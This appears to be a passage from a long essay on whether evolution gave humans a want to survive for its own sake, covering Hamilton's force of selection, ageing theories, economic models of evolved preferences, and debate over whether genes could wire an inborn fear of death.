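Redbacks and salmon die for offspring they have not yet had. A parent can also die for a child who already exists. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favors this sacrifice when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between parent and child, b is the child's gain and c is the parent's loss. When the loss is a death, one can measure b and c in reproductive value, which is an individual's expected contribution to future generations on a scale where a newborn counts as 1.

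Take a mother whose remaining reproductive value is 0.2 because she is near the end of her fertile years. She can save her child, whose value is 1, but she will die doing it. The child shares half her genes by descent, so r = ½:

- gain: ½ × 1 = 0.5
- loss: 0.2

A tendency for mothers to die saving a child can spread when the gain in genetic fitness is larger than the loss. A younger mother with a remaining reproductive value of 0.6 would lose more by dying than the 0.5 she would gain by saving her child. Her fitness can still gain from taking a risk. If she has one chance in ten of dying and is sure to save a child who would otherwise have died, she gains 0.5 and loses 0.06 on average.

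This calculation leaves out everyone else who depends on her. Suppose she has two other young children, and her death would halve the reproductive value of each, from 1 to 0.5. That adds a loss of ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 for each child, or 0.5 in total. Her total loss is now 0.7, so dying would reduce her fitness on balance, even though she is unlikely to have another baby.

The mother doesn't have to do this arithmetic, because love for her child and fear of deep water are enough to motivate her. Hamilton's rule favours neither survival nor self-sacrifice in itself.

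### The force of selection at each age

In 1966, two years after publishing his work on kin, Hamilton worked out how much a change in the risk of death at a given age alters fitness. This is the force of selection. Wensink, Caswell and Baudisch (2016), in *The Rarity of Survival to Old Age Does Not Drive the Evolution*, of senescence, give his formula. Leaving out the minus sign, which only records that a higher death rate lowers fitness, and writing g for population growth to keep it apart from relatedness, it is

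s(a) = (1/T) ∫ₐ^∞ e^(−gx) l(x) m(x) dx

Here l(x) is the chance of surviving from birth to age x, and m(x) is the rate of reproduction at that age. The product l(x)m(x) is a newborn's expected number of births at age x, allowing for the chance that she dies first. The integral adds up these births from age a onwards. The factor e^(−gx) gives later births less weight in a growing population, and T, the average length of a generation, is the same at every age.

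With no population growth, g is 0 and the weighting disappears. Suppose each newborn girl can expect to have one daughter on average, made up of 0.4 at age 20, 0.4 at age 30 and 0.2 at age 40. T is then 28 years. If we set T aside, the force of selection at any age is the share of these births still to come.

| Age | Force of selection | Loss of fitness from a mutation that kills 1% of women at that age |
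|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 1 | 1% |
| 20 to 30 | 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 30 to 40 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Over 40 | 0 | None |

Selection would act as strongly as possible against a mutation that killed girls at age 12, but not at all against one that killed women at age 45.

The force falls with age because an older woman has already had more of her children, and nothing that happens to her now can undo those births. Wensink and colleagues show that it is wrong to explain the decline, as people often do, by saying that old age hardly matters because few wild animals reach it. The figures in the table would be the same if nobody died before 40.

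Adding the same risk of death at every age doesn't change the pattern either. Suppose a new predator kills an extra one per cent of every age group each year. Fewer animals reach old age, but the population also grows one percentage point more slowly, so later births are discounted less. In the formula the two effects cancel exactly. The result can be different if crowding matters or if the predator mostly catches the old.

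### Why bodies age

Hamilton's formula is the basis of the main evolutionary theories of ageing. In the simplest, mutation accumulation, natural selection does little to remove harmful mutations that act late in life, so they build up over the generations, and the body fails from many causes at around the same time.

Another theory, antagonistic pleiotropy, involves genes that help early in life and do harm later. In the imaginary population, a gene that raised births at 20 by a tenth would give its carriers an average of 0.04 more daughters. If it also killed a tenth of its carriers at 35, that average would fall by 0.02. The gene would still spread, and more people would die at 35.

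The disposable soma theory, which Thomas Kirkwood proposed in 1977, holds that an animal has limited resources and can't use the same ones both to repair its body and to produce young. It may therefore leave more descendants if it lets its body decline. Kirkwood argued that accidents and predation make perfect repair wasteful. Wensink and colleagues object that these dangers also kill the young, and so are no general reason to favour reproduction over repair. Experiments and field studies have found little support for the popular prediction that animals in more dangerous surroundings will age faster.

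In all three theories, lifespan is a by-product of what gets genes into the next generation, as we would expect from premise 2. But Hamilton's formula, taken literally, makes a plainly false prediction about humans.

### The missing wall of death

Women stop having children by about 50, but death rates rise only gradually after menopause. If selection against fatal mutations fell to zero at that point, mutations that kill soon afterwards should have accumulated, causing a sudden jump in death rates that biologists call the "wall of death". Yet *Why Men Matter* (Tuljapurkar, Puleston and Gurven, 2007) reports that 31 per cent of people live past 55 in hunter-gatherer populations with a life expectancy at birth of only 33.5 years.

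Part of the answer may be that few genes act at only one age. A gene that helps keep the heart working at 60 probably does the same at 30, so natural selection acts against mutations that damage it because they harm the young. That could slow the decline after menopause, but chimpanzees also need working hearts when young, so it doesn't explain why they lack the long life after reproduction that people have.

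Davison and Gurven (2022), in *The importance of elders*, extended Hamilton's formula to the food people give one another. They compiled figures by age for food produced, food needed, births and deaths among chimpanzees, hunter-gatherers and horticulturalists (people who live mainly from small gardens). They then imagined a group that pools its food and gives every member the same fraction of the food they need. Births fall and deaths rise when food runs short, so they could calculate how much the food produced at each age adds to the group's growth. They reduced the result according to how closely the giver was related to the group and how reliably its members repaid what they received.

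Chimpanzees can feed themselves from about age five and don't produce large surpluses later. Human foragers take up to two decades to learn to forage and then produce more than they eat for much of their lives. At 50, a hunter-gatherer still has 24 per cent of her lifetime contribution through food ahead of her, compared with 2 per cent for a chimpanzee. People over 50 make up 11 per cent of the modelled hunter-gatherer population and account for almost a quarter of these contributions.

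Davison and Gurven converted the effect into births. If a woman lived from 50 to 80 in a group whose members were all as closely related to her as her own children and always cooperated, her food would be worth three to five extra children. With an average relatedness of 0.2 and cooperation half the time, it would be worth 0.7 to 0.8 of a child. The lower estimate is more believable because average relatedness is close to 0.2 in the sharing groups of two foraging peoples, the Mbendjele BaYaka and the Agta. It is modest for 30 years of life, but clearly more than the zero in Hamilton's formula.

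Older people also pass on what they know. Davison and Gurven modelled pupils who were taught for ten years from the age of ten, which doubled the speed at which they learned. In the most favourable case, with close kin, full cooperation and teaching that required very little of the teacher, this raised the group's annual growth from 1 per cent to between 1.06 and 1.12 per cent. They counted only the effect on finding food, so any benefit from knowledge about illness, childcare or settling quarrels would be additional.

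Food-sharing is a limited explanation for long life. Other simulations suggest that sharing food with everyone alike, without repayment, lowers child mortality but doesn't favour long life, so the explanation also depends on kinship or reciprocity. There is little data on how much people over 70 produce. The model also takes menopause as given, so it can explain why women live on after their last birth but not why they stop having children.

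### Fathers over 55

Tuljapurkar and colleagues found another gap in Hamilton's reasoning. His model included only women. In the records they collected, men fathered children until about age 55 among the !Kung of the Kalahari, 60 among the Tsimane of Bolivia, 65 among the Ache of Paraguay, 70 among the Yanomamo of the Amazon and 75 in a group of Gambian villages. The mothers are younger women, whom these men marry after or alongside a first wife.

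Tuljapurkar and colleagues then followed a rare mutation that slightly lowers survival at some age after menopause. In a model with only women, the mutation doesn't change the number of births. When men are included, some die before having children they would otherwise have had, so selection acts against the mutation. Using hunter-gatherer death rates and the age gaps between !Kung husbands and wives, they found that this selection continues until age 65 or 70. Women benefit too, because they carry the same genes.

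The same reasoning doesn't cover a mutation that harms only older women, because it wouldn't reduce the number of children older men have. Selection could still act against such a mutation because older women provide food and care as grandmothers, so the two explanations complement each other. Both rely on recent peoples as a guide to the distant past. Tuljapurkar and colleagues argue from genetic evidence and from differences in body size between the sexes that some men had several wives during much of human evolution, which would have made late fatherhood common.

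Being related to one's neighbours can also shorten life. *Inclusive fitness forces of selection in an age-structured population* (Roper, Green and colleagues, 2023) models small groups with a fixed number of places, in which a young animal can settle only when an adult dies. Where old animals help the young to survive, selection still favours their survival after they stop breeding. At the very last age, when an animal has no time left to help, selection favours its death, even though it gains no offspring of its own, because the death makes room for a young relative. This result depends on the fixed number of places, and it is hard to say how well that assumption fits foragers who could walk to the next valley.

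### How loose the connection is in humans

Davison and Gurven's figures for hunter-gatherers give a rough idea of how much a woman's survival still matters for her genetic fitness at different ages. Each column shows shares of a different total, so the columns can't be added together.

| Age | Own births still to come | Contributions through food still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37% | 66% |
| 40 | 8% | 45% |
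| 50 | Practically none | 24% |

Before a person has children, whatever helps them survive almost always helps their genetic fitness too. A girl who dies at ten loses all the children she might have had, and no ordinary gain could make up for that. In a person's twenties and thirties, the connection is weaker but still strong. Parents have reasons to risk their lives, including to protect their children, but a parent who dies leaves dependants behind.

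Between 50 and about 70, a woman's survival contributes to her genetic fitness mainly through what she does for others, and a man's contributes through that and the children he may still father. Survival contributes little after that, because hunter-gatherers' food production drops steeply in their sixties and horticulturalists' in their seventies, and people have fewer young grandchildren after their mid-sixties. Some selection for survival may continue beyond 70, since a few men have children later and old people have knowledge to pass on, but it must be weak.

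Premise 2 is true, provided "reproduction" includes the reproduction of relatives. But survival matters more than the salmon and the redback suggest. During the first few decades of human life, staying alive was nearly always good for fitness, and selection would have favoured almost any mechanism that reliably kept a young person alive without hindering breeding. A strong motive to survive could have been one such mechanism, even if Buss is right that survival can't be the "master motive".

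The force of selection at a given age measures how much a death at that age reduces the number of descendants a person leaves. The desire to live need not change with it, so it need not fade after 70. A three-year-old will run into the road after a ball, even though the force of selection is at its maximum at that age. A man of 80 snatches his hand away from a hot stove as he did at 20, although no future births depend on it. He has the same nervous system, and losing the capacity for pain once his last grandchild grew up would have given no reproductive advantage.

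The same could be true of a wish to go on living. If it formed in youth, when survival mattered a great deal to fitness, it would persist into old age unless something removed it, and weak selection removes very little. But weak selection would also do little to stop mutations that weakened the wish late in life, just as it does little to stop eyesight and hearing from declining. Surveys and clinical studies are needed to find out whether old people actually want to live less than the young, since this can't be deduced from Hamilton's formula.

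## Evolved wants for means and for ends

A strong motive to survive would have been useful to almost any young ancestor, but wants for food, warmth and distance from predators could have produced much the same behaviour. Premise 3 begins with these wants. An animal that can't work out what sugar is for needs to like the taste. Humans often can work this out. Someone who knows that starvation kills has a reason to eat whether or not she enjoys it. Why, then, does she also have an appetite?

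Several economists have tried to answer this with formal models. They propose that wanting the means makes up for what the agent doesn't know about how means lead to ends.

### The meal a forager wrongly refuses

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) describe an agent who decides once whether to accept or reject an option such as a meal. She succeeds with probability p if she accepts and q if she rejects. When the option is a meal, they usually take success to mean surviving long enough to reproduce. Success has utility x, the strength of her want for the end, and failure has utility 0. Accepting has its own utility y whether or not she succeeds, and y is the strength of her want for the means.

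She doesn't know p and q, but she has signs of them, such as how plentiful game is or whether a rival is guarding the food. From these signs she estimates how much accepting would change her chance of success. Let Δ be the true change, p − q, and δ her estimate of it. Only the size of y relative to x affects what she does, so we can set x to 1. She then accepts when

y + δ > 0

whereas the choice that gives her the best chance of success is to accept when Δ > 0.

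Suppose a forager finds some meat. Her chance of surviving to reproduce is 0.90 if she leaves it and 0.92 if she eats it, so eating actually adds 0.02. But food has been plentiful for years and she underrates the risk of famine. She puts her chance at 0.87 if she stays to eat, so her estimate of what eating adds, δ, is −0.03. If survival is all she wants, she walks away and is slightly more likely to die. If she also has an appetite for meat, worth y = 0.05 to her, she values eating at 0.87 + 0.05 = 0.92 and leaving at 0.90, so she eats.

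Any appetite stronger than 0.03 would correct this choice, but 0.05 is best if she underrates every meal by 0.05. A meal that actually adds 0.01 then looks to her like a loss of 0.04, which is less than her appetite, so she eats it. A meal that actually subtracts 0.01 looks like a loss of 0.06, which is more than her appetite, so she leaves it. With a weaker appetite, she would refuse some meals that help, and with a stronger one, she would eat some that harm.

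Now suppose her circumstances change. She has a secure store of food, and she knows that another meal would lower her chance of surviving by 0.03. Her appetite is still 0.05, so y + δ is 0.02 and she eats anyway. She has judged the facts correctly, and her choice is correct by her own utilities. She wants both to eat and to survive, but her appetite, which used to protect her survival, now outweighs the loss in her chance of surviving.

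The constant error is a simplification. People misjudge some foods more than others, and err more in some seasons than in others, so no single y can correct every choice. Samuelson and Swinkels prove a more general result, in which the best y satisfies

E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0

The left side is the average true effect of accepting when the agent's estimate is exactly −y, which is when she is undecided. If accepting would do her good on average in those cases, a slightly stronger want would improve her choices, and if it would do her harm, a slightly weaker one would. So y = 0 is best if she processes her information without error. If she does make errors, y = 0 is best only if they happen to cancel out when she is undecided.

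### Why not better beliefs?

Selection might instead have improved the forager's judgement. Samuelson and Swinkels think this would be much harder than changing its tastes. A mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, and if animals that like carrots do well, the liking will spread, however complicated the reason. It would take a great many changes to give a brain inborn knowledge of vitamin A and how its effects on the body influence reproduction. They estimate that a summary of what we now know about nutrition would run to thousands of pages and would probably still be less useful than our tastes.

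The model represents this limit by making the agent use the same rule to interpret every sign, however reliable it is. One of the paper's examples shows how a want can help with this. The forager can see exactly how safe it is to eat, p, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Her chance if she doesn't eat is always ⅓, but her impression of that chance is pure noise, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She takes both at face value.

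With y = 0, she is undecided when p equals her impression of q. On those occasions p averages ½, which is better than her true chance of ⅓ if she doesn't eat, so she is refusing too many good meals. With y = ⅓, she is undecided when p is ⅓ below her impression of q. That can happen only when p is between 0 and ⅔, and those values average ⅓, which equals her true chance if she doesn't eat. Some other rules for reading the signs would make y = 0 best in this case, but they would fail in a similar case where the true chance was not ⅓.

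Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept the basic result, which they call Gap Theory because the want fills the gap between the predicted and true value of an act. They object that the model considers only what the agent perceives at the moment and ignores memory. This seems a little unfair, since the agent's signs could include things it remembers. Samuelson and Swinkels also admit that a single rule for all situations is unrealistic. They need only the much safer assumption that people's judgement is less fine-grained than the situations they meet.

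### How strong a want should be

One might expect the best strength for a want to match the value of what it is for. The model gives a different answer. Suppose that the average true effect of accepting, when the agent's estimate is t, is a + bt. Here b measures how far the truth moves when her estimate moves. The best want is then

y = a/b

In the first example, a was 0.05 and b was 1. If her estimates were much less informative, so that b was 0.1, the best appetite would be 0.5, ten times as strong, although a meal she judged neutral would do her no more good than before. When an agent's opinion is nearly worthless, she does better with a want that it can hardly ever override. Samuelson and Swinkels give blinking as an example. People can deliberately hold their eyes open for only a few seconds, and they have probably never had good evidence that not blinking was wise.

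The same reasoning could explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Suppose that each walk through a snake-infested swamp carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and otherwise the walker notices nothing. A poisonous mushroom kills two in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest very sick. Eating the mushroom once is twice as likely to be fatal as crossing the swamp once. But someone who wrongly thinks the mushroom is safe usually falls ill and stops eating it, whereas someone who makes the same mistake about the swamp keeps crossing it, and after 700 crossings has about a 50% chance of having died. So a fear that persists even when people believe the swamp is safe would have saved lives. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a stubborn fear is useful against dangers that kill without first giving a warning.

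Wants can also depend on what is within reach. A hunter deciding whether to go after game may know a good deal about this year's herds and dangers, so it makes sense for her to act on her own judgement. A person with a cooked steak in front of her has only to judge whether she needs the food, and she judges this poorly because she can't foresee a famine. Selection would therefore favour a stronger push towards the steak at hand. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that selection creates this push partly by making the sight of an uneaten steak unpleasant. In one of their numerical examples, an option has a utility of ⅛, but refusing it when it is present lowers utility by ¼, so the push towards accepting it rises to ⅜.

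Survival is at a disadvantage here because a meal's effect on a person's chance of being alive next year is always remote, even when the meal is on the table.

### What the ancestors' experience adds

A forager who reasons perfectly could still lack information that her ancestors' history would have supplied. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, model this as a principal-agent problem, like that of an owner who has to motivate a manager. Nature is the principal, and it "chooses" the utility function of the individual, who is the agent, to maximise her expected offspring. This is a metaphor for selection among ancestors with different wants, and what nature "knows" is whatever stayed constant long enough to affect which of them left more young.

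Natural selection can shape a person's wants to fit what helped her ancestors reproduce, such as eating fatty food for energy, but only she can see where today's food is. If she were born knowing everything that helped them, she could simply want offspring and work out how to have them. But people aren't born knowing, for example, that a mate with a compatible immune system will give them healthier children. Instead, they seem to find that such mates smell good. At the other extreme, her wants could depend on every detail of her surroundings and dictate the right act each time, but then she would have no need to think. Rayo and Robson consider the case between these extremes, where her wants reflect what helped her ancestors and she uses what she knows about her surroundings to decide how to satisfy them.

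They show that, under certain conditions, she will then make the best choice that both sets of information allow if her utility is

U = y + α(x, s)

Here y is the number of offspring, adjusted for quality, whereas in the first model it was the utility of an act. The letter x is now the act itself, such as how much to eat, and s is nature's information. So α(x, s) is a want for the act beyond any offspring it leads to, and it plays the role that y did in the first model.

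In their simplest example, each unit by which she misses the ideal amount costs her more offspring than the last, and both sources of information are right on average but noisy. Say that the ancestral evidence points to 10 portions of meat a week and her own evidence to 4. If her own evidence is three times as precise, the best estimate is ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 4 = 5.5 portions. She will choose 5.5, without knowing what the ancestral evidence is, if her utility is

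U = y − ⅓(x − 10)²

The second term is an inborn liking for about 10 portions. If the ancestral evidence were nine times as precise as her own, the ⅓ would become 9 and she would eat 9.4 portions. If her own evidence were worthless, all the weight would fall on the inborn liking and none on offspring.

Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, though the rivers are more dangerous in total because there are so many to cross. Our ancestors had clear evidence that large animals with fangs and claws are dangerous, and people rarely have a good reason to approach one. They often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether they should depends on the river. Rayo and Robson call this an anecdote, and other explanations are possible, but it matches the pattern in the model.

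In a later version of the paper, Rayo and Robson (2013) say that the strength of a preference depends on how ignorant the individual is of its object's significance, and reject the common view that it is proportional to the object's contribution to fitness. Korb and Brumley take the economists to mean that wants and fitness are unrelated, and rightly argue that this doesn't follow. But Samuelson and Swinkels don't say that wants and fitness are unrelated. They point out that a large benefit a makes for a strong want in the formula y = a/b.

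### Too few children to learn from

A forager with no inborn beliefs about food could learn by trying things, but she would need a way to judge which of them worked. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, imagines an animal that chooses repeatedly between two sources of food without knowing at first which is better. If it judged them by the offspring it had after using each one, it would often be wrong, because no animal has enough offspring to tell. It could learn more from the food itself, which comes much more often. Robson cites an experiment in which great tits chose between two feeding places with unknown chances of a reward. The birds sampled both before settling on one, and came within five per cent of the best possible result.

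Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare an animal that experiments with one born preferring the better option. Option A gives two offspring with probability ⅔ and one with probability ⅓, while option B gives two with probability ⅓ and one with probability ⅔. The first animal tries each option once and commits to whichever gave more, choosing at random if they tie. It commits to A if A gave two and B gave one, which has probability 4/9, or if there is a tie and it happens to pick A, which has probability 2/9. It therefore commits to B one time in three. The animal with an inborn preference always chooses A and has on average 1.67 offspring from its choice, compared with 1.56 for the animal that experiments.

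Survival is an even worse guide to learning than offspring. An animal can't learn from its own death, and until it dies it has survived every choice, good or bad, so it can't use survival to tell which choices were good. Wants for things correlated with survival are therefore clearly better for learning than a want for survival itself, though a person who plans can still take her own death into account.

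Evolution also has to build in fewer wants for means than rules for choices. Robson points out that an animal with an inborn rule for choosing between each pair of N foods would need N(N − 1)/2 rules. For 100 foods, that is 4,950 rules, compared with 100 utilities if the animal likes each food to some degree.

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) shows that an animal with the right utility function can adapt to unknown conditions with a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probabilities. He also shows that any rule that does as well must have the same utility function implicit in it. An observer could attribute an implicit function to an animal that felt nothing of the kind, but Robson and Robalino argue that utility is something more concrete. They cite an experiment in which researchers worked out from two monkeys' gambles how much they valued different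 amounts of juice. When the monkeys then received juice unexpectedly, their dopamine neurons fired at rates that closely matched those values. This is some evidence that a want for a means exists in the brain as a quantity that drives choice. It would be hard to do the same experiment with survival, which doesn't come in different amounts.

### The want for the end is still there

The agent in Samuelson and Swinkels's model wants to eat and also wants to succeed. The model therefore doesn't show that evolution gave us wants for food and safety instead of a want for survival, though people often read these models that way. Samuelson and Swinkels note that selection would work against any agent who placed zero or negative value on success. An agent with no interest in success would ignore everything she knew about when eating was dangerous. Wanting the means corrects her judgement, but only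 if she is using that judgement to pursue the end.

If success means survival, then survival comes first for the forager in only one of the three senses people might mean. It has the most weight among her wants, since certain survival is worth 1 to her and a meal is worth 0.05. It doesn't have absolute priority, because she will accept a 0.03 lower chance of surviving to get a meal. It also isn't the only source of her wants, because she wants the meal even when she knows it will harm her.

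The want for success isn't guaranteed to have the heaviest weight either. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the agent's information is useless and eating is better on average, so the best appetite is at least 1 and she always eats. She still has a positive want for success, but it never changes her choice.

The model also assumes that the agent can think about success. Many animals presumably can't. Samuelson and Swinkels mention moths, which seem to have an urge to fly towards light because they can't assess the benefits of meeting other moths there. Wants for means guide all of a moth's behaviour. Korb and Brumley suggest that all animals were originally like this, guided by feelings, and that the ability to predict consequences came later. They call this speculative, but it is plausible. If so, our ancestors already had a full set of wants that kept them alive before they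 could think about staying alive.

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) simulated animals in roughly this condition. Their prey and predators moved around a square enclosure, used up energy, and died if they ran out. Each newborn had to learn how to behave from scratch. It inherited only four numbers, which set how rewarding it found eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators, and it got no reward for staying alive.

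After nearly 500 generations of prey, eating had become strongly rewarding. In three of the five main runs, most prey had also come to find the sight of predators unpleasant. In the other two, most prey liked the sight of predators but also strongly liked being near other prey, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that keeping together had replaced running away. When they replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from an animal, a serious but not always fatal loss, the animals in all five surviving populations evolved to like the pitfalls rather than fear them. Many animals died there, but food tended to collect around the pitfalls, so going near them was a risky but reasonable way to eat.

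So a population can last for hundreds of generations with wants only for correlates of survival, and some of those wants can draw animals towards danger. But we can't learn from this simulation whether a want for survival would have evolved, because Kanagawa and Doya didn't include a want for survival that could evolve. Korb and Brumley did include a want for success, but they fixed it at 1 and let the want for an act evolve. They also kept the true chances of success constant during each run, so any want strong enough to determine the choice worked as well as a stronger one. A better test would let both wants evolve in changing conditions, in animals able to predict their own deaths.

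### Does "success" mean survival?

Samuelson and Swinkels use "success" loosely. They introduce it as surviving long enough to reproduce, but their example when they assign it a utility is successful reproduction. Elsewhere they call successful descendants the currency of evolution. Korb and Brumley take "success" to mean reproduction. In the models of Rayo, Robson and Robalino, the end is always offspring.

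If success means surviving long enough to reproduce, the model predicts a time-limited want to live. A woman of 55 with grown children has already succeeded, so the model doesn't predict whether she wants another 30 years. If her wish to live has persisted from her youth, it is a side effect of the want that the model predicts.

If success is reproduction, survival is only a means to it, as in Hamilton's formula. Survival has the same role in the Euler-Lotka equation, which Robson and Robalino use in their survey to calculate how fast a population grows, because each chance of surviving only multiplies later births. Korb and Brumley complain that the economists also leave out the reproduction of relatives. Including it would give survival more value late in life, as it does for foragers who feed their grandchildren, but survival would still be a means.

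The model can still produce a want for survival. Selection favours wanting a means for its own sake whenever people misjudge how much it does for the end, and people must often have misjudged how much staying alive would do for their reproduction. A man of 45 who wants nothing except children, and wrongly believes he will have no more, has no reason to avoid a dangerous raid. A direct want to stay alive would keep him at home, and he might go on to have several more children. In this version, people want survival for its own sake, as they do food, although the want evolved because survival was a means to reproduction.

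But it is much harder to attach a want to staying alive than to eating. Samuelson and Swinkels say that selection can tie a utility to the presence of an option only if the option stimulates the senses reliably enough. A sizzling steak, a snake, a wound and a long drop all do. Being alive in ten years does not, so a want for it would have to attach to an idea, which they assume the agent already has.

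## An inborn fear of death

Samuelson and Swinkels assume that their agent already has the idea of success, so they don't ask whether genes could attach a desire to an idea. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued that genes could not do this directly, with the fear of death as his main example. Fearing death isn't quite the same as wanting to go on living, but both require the idea that one's life can end. If Turner is right, the second half of premise 3 is much stronger than the word "may" suggests.

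### Wiring a fear to a concept

Turner started from a problem in AI. Suppose engineers want to build a system that values trees. The system will learn what trees are during training, but nobody can predict which parts of the network will represent them. So the engineers can't write a program in advance that finds the "tree" concept and makes the system value trees.

Genes build a brain under a similar limitation. A newborn has no concept of death. She will form one over several years, probably in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Turner thinks the fine connections there start out more or less random, so the cells that come to represent death will differ from person to person. A gene that tied a particular group of cells to fear might make one child afraid of death and another afraid of something unrelated, such as bicycles.

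The senses are different. The nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in much the same place in everyone, so genes could build a circuit there that responds to the shape of a baby's face and makes it pleasant to see. Turner concluded that genes can build responses to sights, sounds and smells, but not a circuit that becomes active when, and only when, a person thinks about death.

An inborn circuit could avoid this problem if concepts formed at predictable distances from one another. The cells that detect edges are in roughly the same area in all sighted people, and the concept of a person might reliably form at a certain distance from them. Turner answers that people blind from birth use these areas very differently. A circuit that relied on the usual distances would miss their concept of a person, yet they care about others as much as anyone does. This is decent evidence against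 this one mechanism, but it isn't decisive, because neuroscientists know too little about how a brain's layout relates to its concepts.

Turner at first gave less than a 4 per cent chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After a conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, Turner put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at about 8 per cent. At the end of August 2022 Turner lowered this to 3 per cent, partly because of an old dispute about whether chicks peck by instinct. Konrad Lorenz had held that they do, but in the 1950s Daniel Lehrman pointed to research by Zing-Yang Kuo that traced pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg. This is a good reason not to call a behaviour inborn just because a young animal shows it early. But pecking isn't a concept, so it is odd that Turner changed the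 estimate much because of this dispute. None of these estimates is specifically about the fear of death.

### Must genes "scan" the brain?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that Turner had misunderstood how evolution produces traits. Genes don't need to "scan" a finished spine or retina to build one. A mutation changes how a body develops, and if the result works better, the mutation spreads. Nobody can fully explain how genes build a hand, yet they do, so Miller thinks our failure to imagine how genes could build a fear of death is poor evidence that they can't.

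Miller is right about selection, but Turner's argument is about development. Unlike a heart, which forms in the same place in every normal embryo, a concept of death forms from what a child happens to see and hear. It is hard to see how genes could reliably connect such a concept to fear. Turner accepts that selection made people afraid in situations where they were likely to die, and most of Miller's own examples are of this kind. Jumping spiders have extra eyes that watch for predators behind them, and many prey animals have eyes at the sides of their heads. These traits protect animals from particular dangers, and an animal could have all of them without any idea of death.

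Miller also argues that human values are partly heritable, meaning that genetic differences explain some of the differences between people's values. But Turner points out that mathematical ability is partly heritable too, and our ancestors are unlikely to have needed algebra. Genes that affect how well certain parts of the brain learn would be enough to make it heritable. Similarly, a gene that made people more anxious about everything would also make them more afraid of death, without any circuit for detecting thoughts of death.

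Miller argues more convincingly that genes rely on whatever the environment regularly provides. Lungs need air to grow properly, but it would be odd to say that they learn their structure from it. Nearly every child in the past also encountered dead animals and grieving adults. Genes and these experiences together might regularly produce a general fear of death, even though genes alone could not. To show that this is more than a possibility, Miller would need to explain how the experiences help produce the fear.

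### Indirect routes

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agrees that genes can't connect a specific set of cells for "death" to the brain's fear circuits. Even if most people stored the concept within the same millimetre of cortex, the individual cells would differ. But he suggests that genes could have the same effect indirectly, if a learning process made the connection.

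Byrnes doubts that humans are born to fear death at all, but describes an indirect way it could happen. In Byrnes's view, inborn circuits make some experiences rewarding and others unpleasant, and people come to like or dislike whatever they associate with them. Someone with an inborn sense of beauty can grow fond of the Charles River in Massachusetts without having a gene for liking it, especially if she had her first kiss there. Similarly, a child might come to fear death after associating it with pain, suffocation or the loss of a parent. This fear would be general because it would attach to the idea of death itself.

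Other critics of Turner start with signals from inside the body. Animals had systems for regulating energy and avoiding harm long before any of them had a cortex, and those systems now send signals to the cortex. Genes can therefore make hunger unpleasant, while the person learns what food is and where to get it. Thoughts can also activate the older systems: someone who imagines a stranger with a knife may feel her heart speed up. But no bodily signal indicates death the way hunger indicates a lack of food. The body signals only particular troubles, such as lack of air, so this mechanism alone can explain only particular inborn fears, not a fear of death in general.

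Imprinting in birds suggests another route, in which a crude inborn detector can train a much more precise learned one. A newly hatched chick will follow almost any large moving thing that stays nearby, usually its mother. As it follows her it learns to recognise her, and then it follows only her. A chick that meets a human first may follow the human instead.

A fear of death could develop this way only if genes could build a detector for some crude sign of death. Loud noises, fast movements and steep drops are signs of danger, and they would train fears of things like explosions, traffic and cliffs. A cold, motionless body is a better sign of death, but only of someone else's. A child whose fear began there might grow up afraid of corpses. That differs from a fear of one's own death, since an undertaker can stop fearing corpses and still dread dying.

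The most ambitious reply is that genes could pick out the concept of death by examples, wherever it is in the brain. They might build in a few rough conditions: death follows serious illness, it is like dreamless sleep, and it stops others from doing anything. Whichever cells responded most strongly to all three would become linked to fear. The match wouldn't have to be exact, so this could work even in someone who believes in ghosts. It would give people an inborn fear of death in general, which the other routes don't quite do. But children also have to learn what illness and unconsciousness are, so genes would first need a way to pick out those concepts. Turner grants that some very complicated set of genes might manage it, but thinks most ideas of this kind sound plausible but fail when someone tries them.

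If genes linked fear to the concept of death, by this route or any other, we would expect children to become afraid of death soon after they understood it.

### What children understand, and when

Psychologists break the concept of death into several parts, which children learn at different ages. For *Children’s and adults’ understanding of death*, Panagiotaki, Hopkins and colleagues interviewed 43 adults and 93 British children aged 4 to 11. They asked, for example, whether all people die, whether a dead person can come back to life, and whether the dead need food or have dreams. The table gives the percentage whose answers were purely biological.

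| What the person understands | Age 4–5 | Age 6–9 | Age 10–11 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies one day | 53 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| All living things die | 42 | 64 | 86 | 93 |
| The dead can't come back to life | 68 | 74 | 47 | 96 |
| Body and mind stop working | 68 | 60 | 38 | 100 |
| Death comes from a breakdown of the body | 5 | 30 | 52 | 100 |

The groups were small, with 19 children in the youngest and 21 in the oldest. The falls at age 10 or 11 probably don't mean that children forgot what they knew, because more of the older children combined biology with ideas about souls or an afterlife. Those with religious parents were more likely to do so. Children of every age had particular difficulty with dreams. Of the 31 children whose answers about body and mind were neither biological nor religious, 29 thought that a dead person can dream.

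The same mixture appears outside Britain. Astuti's *Understanding mortality and the life of the ancestors* describes how people in Madagascar develop two conceptions of death as they grow up, one in which it ends the processes of life and another in which it begins a new spiritual existence. An inborn fear of death would have to be a fear of both, or somehow of only the right one.

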